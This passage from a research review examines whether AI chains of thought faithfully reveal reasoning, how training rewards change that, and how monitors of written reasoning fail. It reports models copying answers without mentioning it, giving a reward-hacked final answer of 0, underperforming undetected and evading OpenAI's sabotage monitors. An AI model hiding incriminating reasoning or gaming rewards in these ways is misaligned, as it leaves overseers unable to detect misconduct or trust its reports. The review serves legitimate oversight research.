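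Since so few steps are consequential, a judge that called every step inconsequential would be about 98% accurate. The researchers instead had each judge rank the steps and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high if the consequential steps come near the top of the ranking. A random ranking scores about 0.02, the share of steps that are consequential.

Even a perfect judge could not score 1, because the labels come from a limited number of rollouts and contain some noise. Du and colleagues estimated the best achievable score, which they call the noise ceiling, by splitting the rollouts in half and measuring how well the estimates from one half predicted the labels from the other.

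The best prompted judge, Qwen3.6-27B, scored only about a ninth of the ceiling on the familiar problem sets and about a sixth on the new one. Fine-tuning helped a great deal when the chain ended in a wrong answer, and much less when it ended in a correct one:

| | Correct final answer | Wrong final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | about 0.02 | about 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned critics | 0.065 to 0.10 | 0.18 to 0.32 |
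| Noise ceiling | 0.51 to 0.64 | about 0.6 |

Suppose a critic reads 1,000 steps and picks the five it rates most important. About three will be consequential if the steps come from chains with wrong answers, which is close to the ceiling, compared with about one, or none, if they come from chains with correct answers.

Du and colleagues offer two explanations for the difference. Wrong answers often depend on the step where the model states its final answer, and a critic can learn to pick that step without understanding anything else. It may also be easier to recognize an obvious mistake than the idea that made a solution work. The poor results on correct answers matter more to someone trying to learn how a model solves problems.

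The critics hardly improved with size. The one built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model did about as well on familiar problems as the one built on a 27-billion-parameter model. Du and colleagues take this as a hint that the text of a correct solution contains little usable information about which steps mattered. The critics may also have had too few examples to learn from, since their training set was modest and consequential steps were rare in it.

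To judge how much a step matters, a reader also has to know the model's usual behavior as well as the mathematics. The same line, "6 × 12 = 72", doesn't improve the chance of a correct answer for a model that always gets the product right, but improves it a lot for a model that often gets it wrong. Fine-tuning a critic on a model's own chains can teach it some of that behavior, but a judge that reads one chain from an unfamiliar model has to guess.

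Du and colleagues tested only small and mid-sized generators and judges. A frontier judge might do considerably better, particularly on chains by much weaker models, whose likely mistakes it could predict. Frontier generators might also write chains in which the important steps are easier or harder to recognize.

An evaluator who can run the generator can measure advantage directly with rollouts instead of guessing. This takes a lot of compute, since a chain of 300 steps with 50 rollouts per step requires 15,000 continuations. The evaluator must also be able to make the model continue from the middle of its own chain of thought.

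### Does the judge explain its own verdict faithfully?

Judges usually give reasons for their verdicts, and those reasons may be rationalizations too. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested this with judges of summaries. In most of their experiments, a language model wrote two summaries of the same document that differed only in wording, so neither was better. The researchers then labelled one as the work of a language model and the other as the work of an older kind of program. Because the texts stayed the same, any systematic change in the verdict or explanation had to come from the labels.

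The judges were five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In one test, they gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then saw the labels corrected. With an ordinary prompt, they changed their verdict in 76 to 85% of cases, although the summaries were the same. The correction itself may have suggested that their first verdict was wrong.

Other results were less consistent. With an ordinary prompt, swapping the labels alone barely shifted verdicts towards the summary the labels favoured. For three of the judges, nearly all the verdict changes caused by a meaningless badge favoured the summary that carried it. But that measure records only the direction of the changes, so a judge that changed very few verdicts could still get the maximum score.

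The evidence about explanations is weaker. Tapwal and colleagues report that judges' explanations changed a lot even when the verdict stayed the same, with an average distance of 0.75 to 0.81 between the two versions on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures are hard to believe because, by their formula, two texts with nothing in common would score about 0.5. Two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries would have to be further apart than unrelated texts.

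In a test that is easier to interpret, the researchers added redundant sentences to one summary and counted how many explanations favoured the longer text, for instance by praising its detail. With an ordinary prompt, 30 to 55% did. When the prompt told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, the share rose to between 48 and 70%. The list of criteria seems to have given the judges more ways to justify a preference for length.

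Tapwal and colleagues had more success when they made the judge collect its evidence first. The judge wrote notes on each criterion with quotations from the texts, then scored the summaries from those notes alone, without being able to edit them. It changed its verdict in only 5 to 22% of cases after the labels were corrected. It also declared a tie in 82 to 94% of unlabelled comparisons. A tie was the right verdict for these summaries, but a judge that nearly always declares a tie has few verdicts to change. The test doesn't show how well the method would work on texts that differ in quality.

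The experiments covered only small judges and summaries, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. Still, a judge of reasoning could easily behave the same way. It might approve the baker's chain because it ends in the 52 the judge expected, and then write that every step follows from the one before. If the judge rejects a chain and names a faulty step, someone can check that step against the text, whether or not it was the real reason for the verdict. An approval is harder to check because it doesn't single out any step.

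## How does training change what the written reasoning reveals?

When developers use judges' verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning, the choice of reward affects how much a reader can learn from the chain of thought afterwards.

### Rewarding the answer or the steps

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, while a process reward also credits good reasoning steps. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman and colleagues, 2023), an influential early study of process rewards, introduced the PRM800K dataset.

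Neither kind of reward favours faithful reasoning. A model that copies the answer, 52, from the prompt can write the same correct steps as a model that works it out, and both models then get full marks under either reward, even with a perfect judge.

An outcome reward can still encourage a model to rely on its written steps. If a problem is too hard to solve without writing out steps, training favours steps that help the model reach the answer. But those steps only have to help the model, so a reader may not be able to follow them.

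Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, trace this kind of problem to how developers normally train models. Standard reinforcement learning scores each output y to a prompt x separately, as r(x, y). Some failures are visible only when we compare the outputs from related prompts, which requires a score like φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂). Hint experiments make that comparison, but a reward based on a single chain of thought can't include it.

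### Checking chess analysis against an engine

Chess is convenient for testing process rewards because a chess engine can check much of what a model writes about a position. In *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning*, Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two open 8-billion-parameter models on 10,000 example analyses in a fixed format. Each example covered three candidate moves, with details such as what each move captured, how play might continue and the chance of winning.

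The researchers then trained the models on chess puzzles in two ways. One rewarded only the chosen move. The other, which they call verifiable process supervision, also rewarded claims in the analysis that agreed with the engine Stockfish. An ordinary program extracted and checked the claims, so this training didn't need a language-model judge.

| Model and training | Best move chosen | Average error in stated chance of winning | Chose the move it rated highest |
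|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, examples only | 21.2% | 31.0 points | 96.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move rewarded | 53.4% | 45.2 points | 72.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, move and claims rewarded | 53.6% | 21.8 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, examples only | 21.5% | 34.6 points | 97.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move rewarded | 54.1% | 73.2 points | 31.2% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, move and claims rewarded | 54.5% | 28.6 points | 98.5% |

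Rewarding only the move made both models much better at choosing moves but much worse at analysing them. After this training, the Llama-based model contradicted its own ratings in 69% of positions. Its error of 73 points is suspiciously large, since a model that always wrote "50%" could never be off by more than 50. The model may often have rated winning moves as losing, or the measure may count a missing figure as a large error.

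A much smaller model showed a similar pattern on grade-school mathematics. Its accuracy was about 76% whether the researchers rewarded only the answer or the steps as well. Its final answer matched its working in 62.1% of cases when they rewarded only the answer, and in 88.9% when they also rewarded the steps. The detailed results show that rewarding only the answer slightly improved the arithmetic in the steps, from 63.8% correct to 65.8%, although the paper's abstract says it made the arithmetic worse.

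The same reward can produce very different written reasoning. Kim and colleagues also trained models on chess without the example analyses, rewarding only the move. The model with a limit of 2,048 tokens often ran through legal moves without analysing them, while the one with a limit of 1,024 settled on chains of about 200 tokens and chose moves about as well.

These experiments measured whether the written reasoning was valid and whether the answer agreed with it, not whether the reasoning was faithful. When a model picks a move that it rated below another, its written ratings probably didn't determine the choice. Picking the highest-rated move doesn't prove that the ratings determined the choice, because the model could have chosen the move first and then rated it highest.

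### Does the working support the answer?

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tracked the reasoning during training without rewarding it. OpenAI's o3 judged whether each chain of thought supported its final answer fully, partly or not at all. The paper calls this "faithfulness", but a chain that supports its answer would get the top label even if the model had copied that answer. The measure is closer to validity and coverage, although o3 had instructions to overlook minor slips and to ignore whether the answer was correct.

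In one experiment, researchers trained models on only eight mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-3B reached nearly its maximum reward after 55 training steps, and its score on a separate test rose by 10.8 points. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and improved by 29.7 points. Llama's correct answers were much less likely to be supported by its written reasoning, which suggests that it had memorized answers.

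Rahman and colleagues conclude that supportive reasoning predicts which models will learn something general. The evidence is weaker outside mathematics. On science questions, nearly all of the models' correct answers had supporting reasoning, and on graph problems Llama scored about as well as Qwen on this measure. They could tell the models apart there only by also counting how many different supported approaches each one used.

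Fine-tuning a Llama model on worked reasoning before reinforcement learning made its chains of thought more supportive and helped it learn, while fine-tuning on final solutions alone mostly didn't. The worked reasoning could have taught the model mathematics as well as better habits, so the comparison doesn't show that supportive reasoning caused the improvement.

The researchers also checked the judge's labels only on small samples. On 16 outputs from one model, the judge, o3, agreed with two other judges with kappas of 0.75 and 0.65. The researchers describe its agreement with people in another small check as only fair.

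In one of their examples, a reward led a model to give final answers that contradicted its own correct working. They rewarded the model for giving the same answer as most of its other attempts, whether or not that answer was correct. Late in training, it correctly calculated that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a mechanics problem that it had worked out correctly. All its attempts agreed on 0, so it earned the full reward.

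### Rewarding text that predicts behaviour

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, came closer to rewarding faithfulness itself. Their method compares a model's answers to two versions of a question. Suppose a prompt says a professor thinks the baker has 62 rolls left, and the model answers 62. A second model, the simulator, reads the prompt, the chain of thought and the answer, then predicts what the first model would answer without the professor's opinion. If the chain reads "I get 52, but I'll defer to the professor", the simulator can correctly predict 52. If the chain presents 62 as the model's own result, the simulator will probably predict 62 and be wrong.

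A chain counts as faithful if the reader's prediction is right. If the prediction is wrong, the model gets up to ten attempts to rewrite the chain so that it states the cue's influence. Training then makes the successful rewrite more likely and the original less likely. The reward discourages the model from leaving the reader with a wrong prediction, but not from following the professor's cue.

A model could game a simple test by always claiming that a cue swayed it. Hase and Potts therefore used the geometric mean of two shares:

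√(swayed answers identified × unswayed answers left alone).

On one set of logic questions, the simulator identified 12% of the gpt-oss-120b answers that a cue had swayed before training and 87% after training, with false alarms below 3%. Those tests used the same kinds of cue as training. On kinds of cue that Qwen3-235B had not seen in training, its combined score rose from 35% to 70%.

The training worked much less well on other changes to the question:

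- **Cues against an answer:** One such cue was a note marking an option as incorrect. The combined score rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with a rise from 34% to 72% for cues in favour of an answer.
- **Related questions:** A language model wrote variations, for instance by changing "most" to "least". The simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points, and on two of the four sets this was because the answers became easier to predict even without the chain.

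In a published example, a user asks whether eating their husband's doughnut was wrong and adds that they think the answer is no. After training, gpt-oss-120b writes that it would have answered yes but will adjust to the user's view. Hase and Potts state that the original chain didn't mention the user's opinion, but the printed text does mention it, then gives separate reasons for answering no. The original chain mentions the influence without presenting it as a reason, a distinction that also divided the judges in Young's study.

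Of the three studies, this one's measure comes closest to faithfulness because it tests the text against the model's behaviour, but it doesn't examine the computation. A model might learn which cues usually sway it and report them accurately, even if the report played no part in producing the answer. Training methods address the answer's dependence on the written reasoning more directly when they change how information flows from the prompt to the answer.

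### Why rewarding approved reasoning can backfire

Rewarding a chain because a judge approves of it is riskier. Suppose a model copies from an answer key in 20 of 100 training attempts and mentions the key in 15 of those 20. The judge marks down those 15 chains. The model can then score better by solving the problem properly or by copying without mentioning the key.

Suppose a model copies from an answer key in 20 attempts and mentions the key in 15 of them. If training leads it to solve the problem properly in 5 of those 15 cases and copy silently in the other 10, copying falls from 20 attempts to 15, but the share of copying that a reader could detect from a mention of the key falls from 75% to zero. In another case, the training might remove the copying altogether. The judge's scores alone wouldn't show which had happened.

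OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* likewise argues that if developers reward chains of thought (CoT) that look well behaved during reinforcement learning (RL), a model may learn to leave out incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. OpenAI reports that its earlier research showed this can happen.

Training for valid reasoning carries a similar risk. Judges miss many unsupported steps in difficult proofs, so training can favour arguments whose gaps are hard to spot. A program that checks exact claims, as in the chess study, is harder to fool, but it can't show whether the model used those claims to choose its answer.

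Hase and Potts also score the text, but their method lowers the score when the text hides a cue's influence. This protects only against hiding the influences that the researchers vary. They found no transfer between training on cues and training on related questions, so a model could still learn to disclose one kind of influence and not another.

### What developers do

OpenAI has a policy against directly grading the chain of thought when it trains reasoning models, but it found that it had accidentally done so in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking and several Instant and mini models. GPT-5.5 was not affected. OpenAI found no clear loss of monitorability (how well someone can detect misbehaviour from the chain), but it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. The AI safety organization Redwood Research mostly agreed with this analysis in *A review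 of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*.

Anthropic has reported similar accidents. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic disclosed that a technical error affecting Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 had exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function. An earlier error had exposed far fewer chains from Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after noticing it.

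These incidents show that grading can happen despite a policy against it. They are weaker evidence of how much damage it did. If a grader sees the chain, the text can affect the score, but the size of that effect depends on the grader's criteria.

### The change in GPT-6 Astra

A chain of thought can also become less informative when training isn't known to have graded it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, published with the model on 3 September, reports that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Astra is better at controlling what it writes there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without being detected, and it sometimes evades OpenAI's monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI has seen no evidence that it hides messages inside ordinary-looking text.

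Months earlier, OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, which presents this limitation as reassuring for safety.

OpenAI cautions that its findings come largely from tests in which it instructed Astra to evade monitoring. But its system card also reports lower monitorability on standard tests, including some where OpenAI did nothing to encourage evasion, according to a passage quoted in the LessWrong post *Astra is hard to monitor*. OpenAI calls the decrease "substantial" in a passage of the card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

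OpenAI also considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the system that raised those flags read the chain of thought, part of the drop could be because Astra's written reasoning reveals less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI added in a later update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should weigh this lack of failures alongside the limits of monitoring.

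The safety overview doesn't give a cause for the decline, so we can't count Astra as evidence that grading chains makes them less informative. Astra's design is another possible cause. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra is a looped transformer, which passes data through some of the same layers repeatedly. Looping lets a model do more calculation in sequence before it writes a word, so it may depend less on written steps. The safety experts in Fortune's report were less worried about Astra itself than that other companies would take looping further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

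### More valid or more informative?

The case for supervising the steps is strongest when someone will use the reasoning, for instance to learn from a solution or check a calculation. In the chess study, supervising them made the analysis much more accurate without making the moves worse. Leaving the steps unsupervised doesn't guarantee an honest account either, since rewarding only the move produced analysis that was often wrong.

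But a reader could sometimes tell from that flawed analysis that the ratings didn't explain the choice, because the Llama-based model had chosen a move it rated below another. After training on the claims, such contradictions almost disappeared. The model may have started using its ratings to choose moves, or it may only have learned to write ratings that match its choices, and a reader can't tell which from the text.

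Someone monitoring a model for misconduct therefore has reason to prefer a chain of thought that nobody has trained to look good, even if it contains more mistakes. A developer could try to serve both this person and a reader who wants a valid solution by rewarding validity in the finished solution and leaving the chain of thought unscored. That reward might still change how the model writes its chain of thought, so the developer would have to test whether the chain stayed informative.
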